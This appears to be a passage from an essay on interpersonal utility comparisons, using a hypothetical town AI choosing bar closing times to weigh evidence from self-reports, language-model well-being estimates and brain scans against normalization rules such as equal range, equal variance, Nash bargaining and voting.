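Some people think the same-conversion assumption is true. They argue that if a feeling is a certain physical state, or always accompanies one in the same way, then two people in that state feel the same. For response times, the corresponding claim is that everyone's decisions contain the same amount of noise, measured in units of utility. The money experiment provides no evidence for or against that claim. For other signals, there is evidence that people differ in how they turn feelings into reports and brain activity.

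Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends a more flexible version:

U_i = V(A_i, R_i)

A_i is everything available to person i, and R_i lists the personal characteristics, from genes to life experience, that explain why i's tastes differ from other people's. V stands for the psychological laws, the same for everyone, that turn these into utility. Ana can therefore be more sensitive to noise than Ben if something about her explains it. Harsanyi accepts that we know V only roughly and will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but he points out that a mistaken comparison still has meaning. He also admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it greatly or only deceive themselves.

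This answers the meaninglessness reading well, but it doesn't supply the missing rate. To learn V from data, a researcher would need cases where both the characteristics and the utility were known. Every observation that fits one V also fits another in which people with Ana's characteristics feel everything ten times as strongly and show a tenth as much of what they feel.

Harsanyi's 1955 argument was about method. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, he wrote, an unobservable difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Waldner likewise recommended "not postulating any differences unless there is some reason to do so". On this view, it is good scientific practice to make the same-conversion assumption until something counts against it, so the assumption needn't be a discovery about minds. List compares the assumption to how we understand other speakers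 of our own language. When someone says "rabbit", we take them to mean a rabbit and not an undetached part of one, although what they say and do could be made to fit either.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a sceptic who replies that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* supports the sceptic by rejecting three possible scientific reasons for the assumption. The assumption doesn't help to explain behaviour, because Ana's choices depend on how her own preferences compare with one another, not on how they compare with Ben's. It is simpler than a theory with a hidden difference between Ana and Ben, but a theory that doesn't compare them is simpler still. The assumption also simplifies group decisions, but we value that because we want the decisions to be fair, which is a moral reason rather than a scientific one.

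Davidson himself thought that understanding other people already involves comparing their utilities, because we can make sense of them only by reading our own standards of reason and value into what they do. *Two Platitudes* replies that understanding Ana this way requires her to have stronger and weaker preferences, but doesn't require anyone to be able to place them on the same scale as Ben's.

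An AI that has to choose a closing time needs a value for k, so it can't adopt the theory that gives none. That is a reason to assume something, but not evidence for any particular assumption. Harsanyi's rule also gives less guidance than it seems to, because Ana and Ben don't behave alike. One developer can assume that their noise is equal, and another that their boundaries are. Each can claim to have added no unnecessary differences, but the two developers will disagree about whether Ana has more at stake.

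### A mind a thousand times more susceptible

Jevons imagined an extreme failure of the same-conversion assumption, in which one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another to every kind of feeling. He could set the problem aside because his economics never compared two minds. He thought decisions reveal the strength of feelings, as a pendulum's swing reveals the strength of gravity, but only within one person. A physicist can compare gravity in two places by carrying the same pendulum between them, but nobody can use Ana's will to measure another person's feelings.

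The economist Ian Little thought such doubts amounted to doubts about whether other people have minds. Narens and Luce (1983) quote his argument at length in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*. Little wrote that if a man's behaviour is evidence that he has a mind, it is also evidence of whether he is happy or miserable. If a man looks and acts miserable all his life, and everyone who knows him well agrees that he is, Little thought it would be nonsense to say that he might be the happiest of men.

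Narens and Luce accept that people who know each other well come to agree about whose preference is stronger, but they show that such agreement proves little. Suppose Ana doubles Ben's utilities when she compares them with her own, and Ben halves Ana's when he compares them with his. They will agree on every comparison. They would also agree on every comparison if Ana tripled Ben's utilities and Ben divided hers by three, though some of the results would differ. They may agree simply because one of them has adopted the other's view.

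Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, makes a case close to Little's. He thinks that economists who refuse to look beyond preference rankings resemble solipsists, who doubt everything outside their own minds. In his example, four kindergarten children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and a fifth prefers y, because under x she will die a long and terrifying death. The rankings alone favour x by four to one, but anyone who learns the details will switch to y. Pearce proposes estimating other people's welfare by starting from a reasonable guess and revising it using whatever evidence there is.

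This approach also makes it possible to say how Jevons's doubt differs from an ordinary one. Let r be the factor by which Ana's feelings exceed what the same-conversion assumption implies. By the standard rule for updating beliefs,

odds of r = 1,000 against r = 1 after the data = odds before the data × P(data if r = 1,000) / P(data if r = 1)

In Jevons's case, both values of r make every observation equally likely, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds never change. This doubt does exceed ordinary scientific doubt in one respect. Scientists who are unsure between two theories can usually hope for an experiment that would favour one of them, but here each new signal needs its own same-conversion assumption before it can be evidence about r.

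The starting odds can still strongly favor one answer. People share a common ancestry and have similar nervous systems, so it would be astonishing if one of them felt everything a thousand times as strongly as another. In Pearce's example, even a difference of that size might not matter. If each of the four children were a thousand times more susceptible than the fifth, their gain would be like four thousand ordinary children each getting 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and most people still wouldn't trade a child's life for that. No reading of the objection constrains an AI in such a case.

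The town's choice between closing the bars at ten (plan x) and late bars with soundproof windows (plan y) is much closer, and y is better only if k is above 0.9. If the AI uses response times and the same-conversion assumption to estimate k at 20, x is better only if Ana is more than 22 times as sensitive as estimated, and the AI can reasonably dismiss that possibility. If the estimate is 1, a hidden difference of just over 11 per cent is enough to make x better. People differ by more than that in height, and we have no reason to think they differ less in how much a bad night hurts them.

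## What words and bodily measurements add

Ana can tell the town things that her choices and response times don't show. She might write that she sleeps three hours on band nights and has started making mistakes at work, while Ben writes that an early closing would be a pity. Most people reading both messages would think Ana has more at stake. A language model can read thousands of such messages, and researchers have tested how well models estimate people's well-being from what they say.

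### Estimating well-being from words

*Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* reports three studies in which people described how satisfied they were with their lives and how much autonomy they had, and also filled in standard questionnaires. GPT-4's estimates of life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.75 with the questionnaire scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 and the questionnaire would rank two randomly chosen people in the same order about 77 per cent of the time. For autonomy, the correlation was only 0.49.

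The task is harder when people talk about their day. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) used 12,285 short phone recordings in which 934 young adults in the United States described their situation, thoughts and feelings (*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*). The researchers trained models on some participants and tested them on others. The correlation between the models' estimates and what people reported feeling at the time was 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. Most of the models' accuracy came from what people said, and features such as pitch and rhythm added little. Hiding words like "happy" and "angry" made the estimates only slightly worse.

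Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, gave twelve language models transcripts of 111 people in Scotland, each talking for a minute or two about a typical day in the COVID-19 lockdown. The highest correlation between the models' predictions and people's scores on a well-being questionnaire was 0.44. A correlation of that size would put two people in the right order about 65 per cent of the time.

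Current models may be more accurate than these, but all three papers measure accuracy against what people report about themselves. If Ana and Ben feel equally bad, but Ana rates her life 3 out of 10 and Ben rates his 5, a perfectly accurate model would still predict 3 and 5. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* makes a similar point, that language-based assessments, like rating scales, "are not objective truths".

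An AI can apply one standard to everyone's words if the town uses the same model for everyone. The twelve models that Loweimi and colleagues tested gave the same 111 people average scores between 54 and 86, while the people's own questionnaires averaged 92. If one model scored Ana and another scored Ben, the difference could easily come from the models. Using a single model removes that problem, but Ana and Ben may still describe the same tiredness differently, she as "a bit tired" and he as "destroyed".

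Some researchers ask models to predict well-being from a survey profile, without any of the person's own words. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six recent models the age, income, attitudes and other details of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied on average, and that satisfaction varies more among the poor. But their predictions varied too little from person to person. Among people with the same income position, the typical spread of life satisfaction was 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 in GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions and 1.64 in Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

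Some of this narrowing is reasonable. If a profile accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's satisfaction, the best possible guesses will vary half as much as the true answers. But a town that used such guesses to measure what people stand to lose would miss anyone much more miserable than others with the same profile. In Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, four older models made especially large errors about people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

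Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found an error that bears on conversion factors. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in countries with low human development than in countries with high human development, but the models predicted nearly the same slope for both. An AI that relied on them would therefore underestimate how steeply satisfaction rises with income in poor countries. This error matters for the comparison between rich and poor that Robbins said economists could not make.

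### When the same number means different things

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how differently people use the same rating scale. They assume that a person's rating follows

rating = shift_i + stretch_i × w

where w is the rating that people would give on average if they were in person i's state. The shift raises or lowers all of a person's ratings. The stretch sets how far their ratings move when their state changes.

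To estimate both numbers, Benjamin and colleagues asked calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. Some showed a picture and asked, for example, how dark a circle was. Others were vignettes that briefly described a situation, such as how well someone remembers things. The main sample was 3,358 online workers in the United States, who answered 18 of these questions on a slider from 0 to 100, along with questions about their own lives.

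The shift varied between people with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95 per cent of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. For the same change in state, someone at the top of that range moves the slider four times as far as someone at the bottom.

The correction seems to remove a real distortion. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100, and separately to give it in feet and inches. If differences in scale use and random errors were the only problem, a correct adjustment would bring the standardised slope between the two answers to 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

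Such a correction could change the town's decision. Suppose plan x closes the bars at ten, while plan y lets them stay open until two and pays for soundproof windows. Ana rates her life 10 points higher under x than under y, and Ben rates his 15 points lower. Because the AI compares changes in ratings, each person's shift cancels out if it stays the same from one rating to the next. The stretch doesn't cancel out, so the AI has to divide each change by that person's stretch. Their choices between gambles put Ana's gain at 0.9 units of her scale and Ben's loss at 1 unit of his, so k is 0.9 times Ben's corrected loss divided by Ana's corrected gain.

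| Ana's stretch | Ben's stretch | Ana's corrected gain from x | Ben's corrected loss from x | k | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 1.35 | y |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.45 | x |

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals in this way, because 18 questions don't measure one person's stretch well enough. The typical standard error was 0.27, so an estimate of 1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, which is nearly the whole range in the sample. They correct averages and other statistics for groups instead. These corrections hardly changed which characteristics went with higher life satisfaction, but they cut the variance of people's reported well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that cut came from removing random errors in people's answers, and the rest from correcting for differences in scale use.

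More questions would make individual estimates more precise. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 388 in a follow-up survey by Benjamin and colleagues would reduce it to about 0.06. A person's stretch is also fairly stable, with nearly 90 per cent of its variance persisting over a median of seven weeks. So the town could find out whether Ana uses a narrower part of the scale than Ben if both answered enough questions.

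Ana may not rate her life the way she rates circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question. Vignettes are closer to the subject, and people's ratings of them had a correlation of 0.39 with their ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the pictures. But suppose Ana and Ben both rate a life in which music keeps them awake until two, and Ana gives it 20 while Ben gives it 60. Ana may use lower numbers for the same feeling, or the noise may really be worse for her. If it is worse for her and the AI treats the gap as a difference in scale use, it will remove the sensitivity it was supposed to measure.

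The same question arises when comparing countries. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Using Vignettes to Correct for Individual-Specific Scale Biases*, studied older people in ten European countries and attributed much of the raw difference in life satisfaction between countries to how people use the scale. That conclusion depends on the vignettes meaning the same thing in all ten countries.

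A researcher can show Ana and Ben the same circle but can't give them the same feeling. The slider runs from "Lowest level possible" to "Highest level possible". If Ana's feelings range ten times as widely as Ben's, but each takes the ends to mean the limits of their own experience, they could give identical ratings throughout, and their answers about circles would not show the difference. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their corrected scores "true" well-being, and describe a comparable scale as "necessary but not sufficient" for conclusions about welfare. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, adds that even if everyone used the scale alike, a step from 20 to 30 might not be the same size as a step from 70 to 80. An AI that adds up gains and losses needs those steps to be equal or needs to know how they differ.

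### Pain and brain scans

A brain scan doesn't depend on how someone uses words or numbers, and pain is a good test because researchers can apply the same heat to everyone. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) heated the skin of 101 healthy adolescents and adults to 48°C during brain scans and asked them to rate the pain from 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 and averaged 3.9.

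The heat changed activity in many parts of the brain, but people who reported more pain did not show more activity. Hoeppli and colleagues then tried the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern across many brain regions that responds to small changes in one person's pain, published by Tor Wager and colleagues in 2013. Everyone in the new experiment showed the pattern, but its strength barely correlated with their ratings (0.002). A model trained on the experiment's own scans reached a correlation of 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Yet the scans clearly responded to small differences in heat applied to the same person, so they could help show whether one temperature hurts Ana more than another, but not whether it hurts her more than it hurts Ben.

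Voice recordings can have a similar limitation. In *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, speech was linked to mood or stress mostly within individual students, so a change in a student's voice went with a change in that student's state. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* also follows each person over time, using reports employees already write for work. In the choice of a closing time, this kind of tracking would show when Ana has had a bad week by her own standards.

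Hoeppli and colleagues trust the ratings more than the scans. They found that people who reported little pain also needed a larger rise in temperature above 43°C before they reliably reported more pain, as one would expect if they felt the heat less. These people did not differ from the others in age, sex, anxiety or depression. This is good evidence that people weren't simply labelling the same feelings differently, but it doesn't rule out differences in how they used the scale. Someone who uses only a small part of the slider, but makes errors as large as anyone else's when placing it, will also seem worse at telling temperatures apart. Benjamin and colleagues found that such errors were large.

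*Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* found that participants who reported more pain relief also showed larger drops in activity in several brain regions that process pain. However, the analysis pooled people who had received an opioid with people who had not. If the drug lowers both reported pain and brain activity, the two will be correlated across the whole sample even if neither tracks differences among people who took the same drug.

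If scans and ratings disagree, the AI has learned something, though less than it needs. Suppose each signal is proportional to how much pain a person feels:

rating_i = b_i × pain_i

brain activity_i = g_i × pain_i

If Ana's rating is twice Ben's but their brain activity is the same, then b, g or both must differ between them. The AI can look for the cause, for example by testing how Ana uses rating scales. But it still couldn't detect that Ana's pain was greater if her b and g were both smaller in the same proportion. A third signal wouldn't solve this, because it would add a third unknown factor.

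Comparing signals can therefore expose a distortion in one of them, but not one that affects all of them equally. Most everyday doubts concern a single signal, such as the doubt that Ben exaggerates, that Ana comes from a family that never complained, or that one of them rates everything seven out of ten. An AI with several signals can investigate these doubts, but it cannot investigate Jevons's doubt about a uniform difference in feeling.

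Brain scans may also help when people have a reason to lie. In 2009 Ian Krajbich and colleagues scanned people whose group was deciding whether to buy something that would benefit all its members. Each person is tempted to understate what the purchase is worth to them and let the others pay. The researchers used the scans to guess each person's value and set the payments so that each person did best by being honest. They had assigned those values beforehand in money, so the experiment tested whether scans can support honest reporting, not whether the money mattered more to one person than to another.

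### Comparisons people already make

When people write about one another, they often compare how they are faring, for example by saying that being laid off hurt one brother more than the other, or that a child needs the window seat more than her father does. Philosophers and economists call such rankings of person-and-situation pairs extended preferences. Arrow's extended sympathy relied on them.

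Kopec and Wang's snack exercise shows how a group can reach such a ranking. Four people first vote for a snack that all of them will get, and the snack bar wins with two votes, from Matt and from Cade, who is vegan. The group later ranks the pairings of each person with their favourite snack. Cade with the bar comes first and Matt with the bar comes third, although it was the first choice of both. By then the group has learned that Cade can't eat any of the other snacks, which the votes didn't show.

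This ranking may mix two kinds of comparison. The students are supposed to judge how good it would be for each person to get their favourite, which is a comparison of levels. But Cade's diet mainly affects how much Cade would lose without the bar, which is a comparison of units. Cade might enjoy the bar no more than Matt does. An AI that learns from people's comparisons would have to find out which kind they mean, because the weighted sum requires comparisons of units.

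Kopec and Wang suggest that comparing utilities is fine if all members of a group know what each outcome would be like for the others and agree on how to rank the outcomes and gambles over them. A language model's agreement with common human comparisons would be evidence that people agree, but not that they have this knowledge. The model learned from text in which people make those comparisons, so it would probably reach the same verdicts whether or not they were accurate. A model trained only on the writings of Robbins's high caste would probably agree that the caste gets more satisfaction than others from the same income.

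Agreement about a comparison is better evidence when it comes from people who can check the comparison. Someone who played in a band at twenty and became a nurse at thirty knows something about both sides of the town's dispute. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) argues that remembering and planning already involve comparisons between different minds, because people's psychology changes over time. A person who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two sets of tastes and feelings. Pivato thinks it plausible that, if we trust her to do that, people can make at least some comparisons with others too.

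Pivato also shows how to build such judgements into a larger system, even if people can accurately compare themselves only with those psychologically close to them. Ana can compare herself with a night-shift nurse who likes live music, the nurse can compare herself with a barman who used to play, and the barman can compare himself with Ben. Linking these judgements gives a comparison between Ana and Ben that none of them made directly. Different chains between the same two people must not contradict each other, and an AI that had read many people's accounts could look for contradictions.

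The method has trouble with fine comparisons because small errors can compound. If each person in a chain of twenty links overrates the next by 5 per cent, the comparison between the first person and the last will be off by a factor of about 2.7. The chains could also agree and still be wrong. For example, if everyone underrates the feelings of quiet people, every chain between Ana and Ben might err in the same direction.

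### Does understanding people require a shared scale?

Davidson held that understanding people already involves comparing them. If he is right, an AI that could interpret Ana and Ben well would not need a separate theory to find k.

*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes Weintraub's 1998 reply that we can interpret people's behaviour without being able to compare the strength of their preferences. In her view, interpretation only requires us to assume that "agents' utilities straddle the same interval", meaning that everyone's scale has the same top and bottom. The number the interpreter gets for each person therefore comes from this assumption.

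Weintraub seems right in this reply, and may even concede too much. Suppose two AIs read all of Ana's and Ben's messages. One puts both people on the same interval, and the other makes Ana's interval twice as wide and assumes that she needs twice as much feeling to use any given word. Both AIs will expect her to write "unbearable" on the same nights, and both will know that she means the noise and wants it to stop. They understand her equally well, so understanding her doesn't require even the assumption that Weintraub thinks we must make.

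Gandjour describes Rossi's 2011 attempt to repair Davidson's argument. Rossi's principle of similarity is that when we interpret other people, we believe they would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. Gandjour takes this to include how strong the preferences are. If this belief is justified, the AI can work out how much Ana minds the noise by estimating how much anyone would mind it in her place.

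Whether the principle is plausible depends on what counts as the same circumstances. If they include only the noise and the early shift, it is often false, since two nurses on the same street can react very differently. It is more plausible if they also include Ana's nerves, upbringing and past, but then nobody else has ever been in her circumstances. Gandjour objects that the principle also doesn't cover the comparison the town needs, between Ana in one situation and Ben in another. On his account, the AI could compare ratios, finding for example that Ana wants quiet three times as much as she wants new windows, while Ben wants to play twice as much as he wants better pay. It still couldn't tell whether Ana wants quiet more than Ben wants to play.

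### Which comparisons the evidence supports

The unknowability reading is too strong if it means that evidence never helps. Researchers can test whether Ben uses higher numbers than Ana for the same circle, whether a model's estimates stay accurate for people who weren't in its training data, and whether a brain signal tracks reported pain across people.

Large differences are easier to establish. Pivato compares Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp along with his. Zara is better off on any account of well-being. Pivato thinks such crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

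Similarly, suppose that in the town Ana's rating were only 2 points higher under x, while Ben's was still 15 points lower. If Ana had a stretch of 0.4 and Ben one of 1.6, her corrected gain would be 5 points and his corrected loss about 9, so y would still be better. The AI could then recommend y without knowing how either of them uses the scale, unless they differ more than nearly everyone in the sample of Benjamin and colleagues or use the scale differently when they rate their own lives.

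With the original ratings of 10 and 15, the AI would need better measurements. If several hundred calibration questions put both stretches close to 1, and repeated ratings averaged out the random errors, Ben's loss would be about one and a half times Ana's gain, so y would be the better plan after correcting for scale use. But x would still be better if Ana felt more than one and a half times as much as Ben for each point on the corrected scale. More ratings, messages and scans can't test whether she does unless someone first assumes how feelings translate into at least one of these signals.

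Pivato's model allows for such cases by leaving some pairs unranked, which is compatible with both the unknowability and the meaninglessness readings. An AI that follows a partial ranking can still reject the late bars without windows, but it can't choose between x and y without a further assumption or rule.

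## Fixing a common scale by rule, and checking what depends on it

When the evidence doesn't determine k, a designer can still choose a value for it by adopting a normalization, a rule that gives everyone's utility function some common feature before the AI adds them up. The rule fixes how the AI will treat Ana's and Ben's numbers, but it doesn't show how their feelings compare, and different reasonable rules give different values for k.

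The town's four plans illustrate this. They are early closing (x), late bars with soundproof windows (y), late bars without the windows (z) and late bars without live music (w). Ana values them at 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1, 1 and 0. If one unit on Ben's scale counts as k units on Ana's, y beats x when k is above 0.9.

### Equal range

The simplest rule sets each person's worst plan at 0 and best plan at 1. Ana's and Ben's numbers already have this form, so k is 1 and y wins by 1.1 to 1.

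Equal range is easy to explain and limits how far any one person can move the total, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose Clara lives across town, goes to the river perhaps once a year, and ranks the plans as Ben does. The rule gives her slight preferences the same range as everyone else's, and y now leads x by 2.1 to 1.

People can also gain by lying. If Ana reports that the windows are worth nothing to her, her value for y falls from 0.1 to 0, and x ties with y and z.

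The result also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds plan v, which is plan w plus a ban on Ben's band playing anywhere in town. Ana gains nothing from it, so she values it at 0. Ben values it at −1, as far below w as y is above w. Although nobody wants v, Ben's values now run from −1 to 1, so equal range halves each of his units, k falls to 0.5, and x wins.

List describes a more general approach that avoids this dependence. The designer picks two states of affairs and declares that moving from the first to the second is an equal gain for everyone. List suggests a bundle of goods that leaves a person deprived and one that gives them all they could use. Each person's preferences among gambles show how large their other gains are relative to that move, so this one declaration is enough to compare units. If the designer also declares that everyone is equally well off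 in each of the two states, the AI can compare levels as well.

For example, the town might declare that going from homelessness to a secure home is worth the same to everyone. Suppose their choices between gambles show that one unit on Ana's scale is 2 per cent of that gain for her, and one unit on Ben's is 1 per cent of it for him. Then k is 0.5 and x wins. Adding plan v makes no difference, because neither declared state is on the list of plans.

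Equal range is a special case of this approach. List allows the significant states to differ from person to person, and equal range uses each person's own worst and best plans. But those plans are rarely significant in the way homelessness is. Ana's worst plan is a noisy street, and Clara's is having one bar fewer to visit in a year. The declaration about homes is easier to defend, although it may be false if "gain" means felt satisfaction, since some people probably suffer more from homelessness than others do. List presents these declarations as normative assumptions and doesn't claim that evidence supports them. (Hausman's zero-one rule covers everything a person can conceive of, not only the plans on a list.)

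### Equal variance

Under equal range, Ben has an advantage that is easy to miss. He gives two of the four plans the top value, while Ana likes only one of them much. If we draw two plans at random, Ben's values for them will typically be further apart than Ana's, so he has more influence on how the AI ranks them. Equal variance removes this advantage. It divides each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from that person's average:

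k = standard deviation of Ana's values ÷ standard deviation of Ben's values

Ana's standard deviation is 0.421 and Ben's is 0.5, so k is 0.84. That is below 0.9, and x now wins by about 2.38 to 2.24.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this rule in 2013. One advantage is that someone who exaggerates by pushing every value to the top or bottom of the scale also raises their own standard deviation, so the rule shrinks all their numbers.

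Unfortunately, equal variance is even more sensitive to the list of plans. Plan z is never better than y for either person, so the town loses nothing by crossing it off. Yet crossing it off changes the winner:

| Plans on the list | k under equal range | Winner | k under equal variance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, w | 1 | y | 0.84 | x |
| x, y, w | 1 | y | 0.95 | y |
| x, y, z, w and a near-copy of x | 1 | y | 0.97 | y |
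| x, y, z, w and v | 0.5 | x | 0.52 | x |

With z on the list, Ben likes half of the plans, so his values are as spread out as values between 0 and 1 can be. Without z he likes one plan in three, and his standard deviation falls to 0.471. Ana loses one of her two zeros, so her value of 1 for x makes up more of her list, and her standard deviation rises to 0.450. Together these changes raise k from 0.84 to 0.95, past 0.9, even though nothing about Ana, Ben, x or y has changed.

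The third row may be the strangest, because adding a closing time of one minute past ten makes x lose even though both people regard that time as the same as ten. Ana now has two plans she loves, so her values are more spread out and the rule shrinks them.

A designer could reasonably reply that a standard deviation should weight each plan by how likely the town is to adopt it, since counting every plan once treats them all as equally likely. This weighting deals with near-copies, because two copies would share one probability. But someone then has to supply the probabilities. A designer who gives z a probability of zero, because y is at least as good for everyone, gets the second row of the table and recommends y.

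Ben can produce much the same effect by lying. If he reports that z is worth nothing to him, his standard deviation drops to 0.433, k rises to 0.97 and he gets y, even though he would have been happy with z.

### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that doesn't need k. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if Ana and Ben fail to agree, and picks the plan or lottery over plans that maximizes

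(Ana's expected utility − her utility from the fallback) × (Ben's expected utility − his utility from the fallback)

The rule subtracts the fallback's utility from each person's utility, so the zeros of their scales don't matter, and it multiplies the results, so the units don't matter either. Nash showed that this is the only rule for two people that doesn't depend on units or zeros, never picks an outcome when another would be better for both people, treats them symmetrically, and makes the same choice when someone removes options it didn't pick.

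Let w be the fallback, which gives both people 0. In a lottery that yields y with probability q and otherwise x, Ana's expected utility is 1 − 0.9q and Ben's is q. The product of the two is q − 0.9q², which is highest when q is 5/9. The AI therefore recommends that lottery, which gives Ana an expected utility of 0.5 and Ben about 0.56. Removing z doesn't change the recommendation, because the lottery never yields z.

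The lottery does depend on the fallback:

| If they fail to agree | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Chance of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan w | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| A coin toss between w and z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Plan v | 0 | −1 | 0.06 |

In the last row, Ana's side has managed to make a town-wide ban on Ben's band the fallback if the two sides disagree. She wouldn't enjoy the ban, but the threat of it gets her a 94 per cent chance of early closing. If the fallback is plan z, Ben has everything he wants and won't accept any early closing, so the AI recommends y. If the fallback is plan x, any other outcome would leave Ana worse off, so the bars close at ten. Choosing the fallback means deciding who starts with the right, a question that also arose when Ben offered to pay Ana for her lost sleep.

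Nash bargaining requires no judgment about whose loss is greater, which is attractive to someone who thinks there is no such fact but a serious defect to anyone who thinks there is one, because an AI following the rule would ignore that fact even if it knew it. If new evidence showed that Ana suffers ten times as much from a noisy night as Ben does from a silent one, the lottery would stay the same. The rule also sets its own rate for trading one person's gain against the other's, treating a 1 per cent cut in Ana's gain over the fallback as just balancing a 1 per cent rise in Ben's. An onlooker who assumed that the AI was maximizing a weighted sum could explain the lottery only by supposing that k is exactly 0.9, the value at which x and y tie.

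Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, groups Nash's rule with the sum with equal ranges and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as rules that choose without comparing people's utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain over the fallback. With w as the fallback, Nash's rule gives y a chance of 5/9, the sum with equal ranges chooses y with certainty, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives y a chance of 10/19, so a designer who refuses to compare utilities still has to choose among the rules. Pivato points out that other bargaining rules do require comparisons and follow from conditions that may be just as desirable, so refusing to compare doesn't guarantee a good bargain.

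### One person, one vote

Voting seems to be a more familiar way to avoid k. Suppose the town has 40 residents like Ana and 60 like Ben. In a vote between x and y, y wins by 60 to 40 without anyone saying whose preference is stronger.

We can still work out when the vote agrees with a weighted sum. In Ana's units, x is worth 40 and y is worth 4 + 60k, so y has the higher sum when k is above 0.6. If k is 0.5, the winning plan has the lower sum. A town that wants the highest sum can therefore rely on the vote only if k is above 0.6, though people can vote without assuming this.

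A majority vote between two plans gives the same result as adding up people's utilities after rescaling them so that everyone's gap between those two plans is 1. A vote between a different pair of plans sets a different gap to 1, so the votes don't share a fixed scale. This is why majority preferences can run in a circle.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that ordinary training on human feedback resembles a related procedure, which answers each question by drawing a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. Each labeller's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that question. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and that the system gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a system trained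 on pooled labels has, on average, exactly the same effect on each person's welfare as the random draw.

One advantage of this procedure over equal range and equal variance is that nobody can gain by misreporting if labellers always pick the answer they prefer. When the AI draws Ana's name, she can do no better than ask for x. But the procedure ignores how strongly people prefer an answer, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when each person's chance of being drawn is the same on every question. The worst cases involve a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority that weakly prefers the opposite.

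They then tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four, because the preferences didn't have that lopsided structure. But the test assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so it could have missed a small group that cares intensely.

### Varying k

A designer can leave k open and have the AI try every value that the evidence allows to see whether its recommendation changes.

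If the evidence puts k between 1 and 3, the AI should recommend y. The lead of y over x is k − 0.9, which is between 0.1 and 2.1 and so always positive. The town can choose y without knowing exactly how much better it is.

If k is between 0.5 and 2, plan x is best at the lower end of the range and plan y is best at the upper end. Plans z and w are never best. The AI can report that only x and y remain, and that the choice between them depends on whether k is above 0.9.

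The AI only needs to check the two ends of the range, because y's lead over x is linear in k. If y leads at both ends, it leads everywhere in between. With many people, the AI can test y against x by giving everyone who would gain from y the lowest conversion factor that the evidence allows and everyone who would lose the highest. Suppose every resident's factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2 on the shared scale. The 60 residents like Ben then gain at least 60 × 1 × 0.8 = 48, and the 40 like Ana lose at most 40 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 43.2, so plan y is better even in the worst case.

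Averaging over the possible values of k cannot alone break the remaining deadlock, because the result depends on whose unit is held fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. In Ana's units, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.6 or 2.1, an average of 1.35, so y looks better. In Ben's units, one of Ana's units is worth 2 or 0.5, so x averages 1.25 and y averages 1.125, and x looks better. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and nothing in Ana's or Ben's choices favours fixing one unit over the other. An AI that averages over k has to get a fixed unit from somewhere else, such as a declaration of List's kind.

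The ends of the range also depend on assumptions. Someone who fully accepts Jevons's doubt will allow any positive k, and the check then rules out only z and w. In that case, it may be more useful to report how wrong an estimate of k would have to be to change the recommendation.

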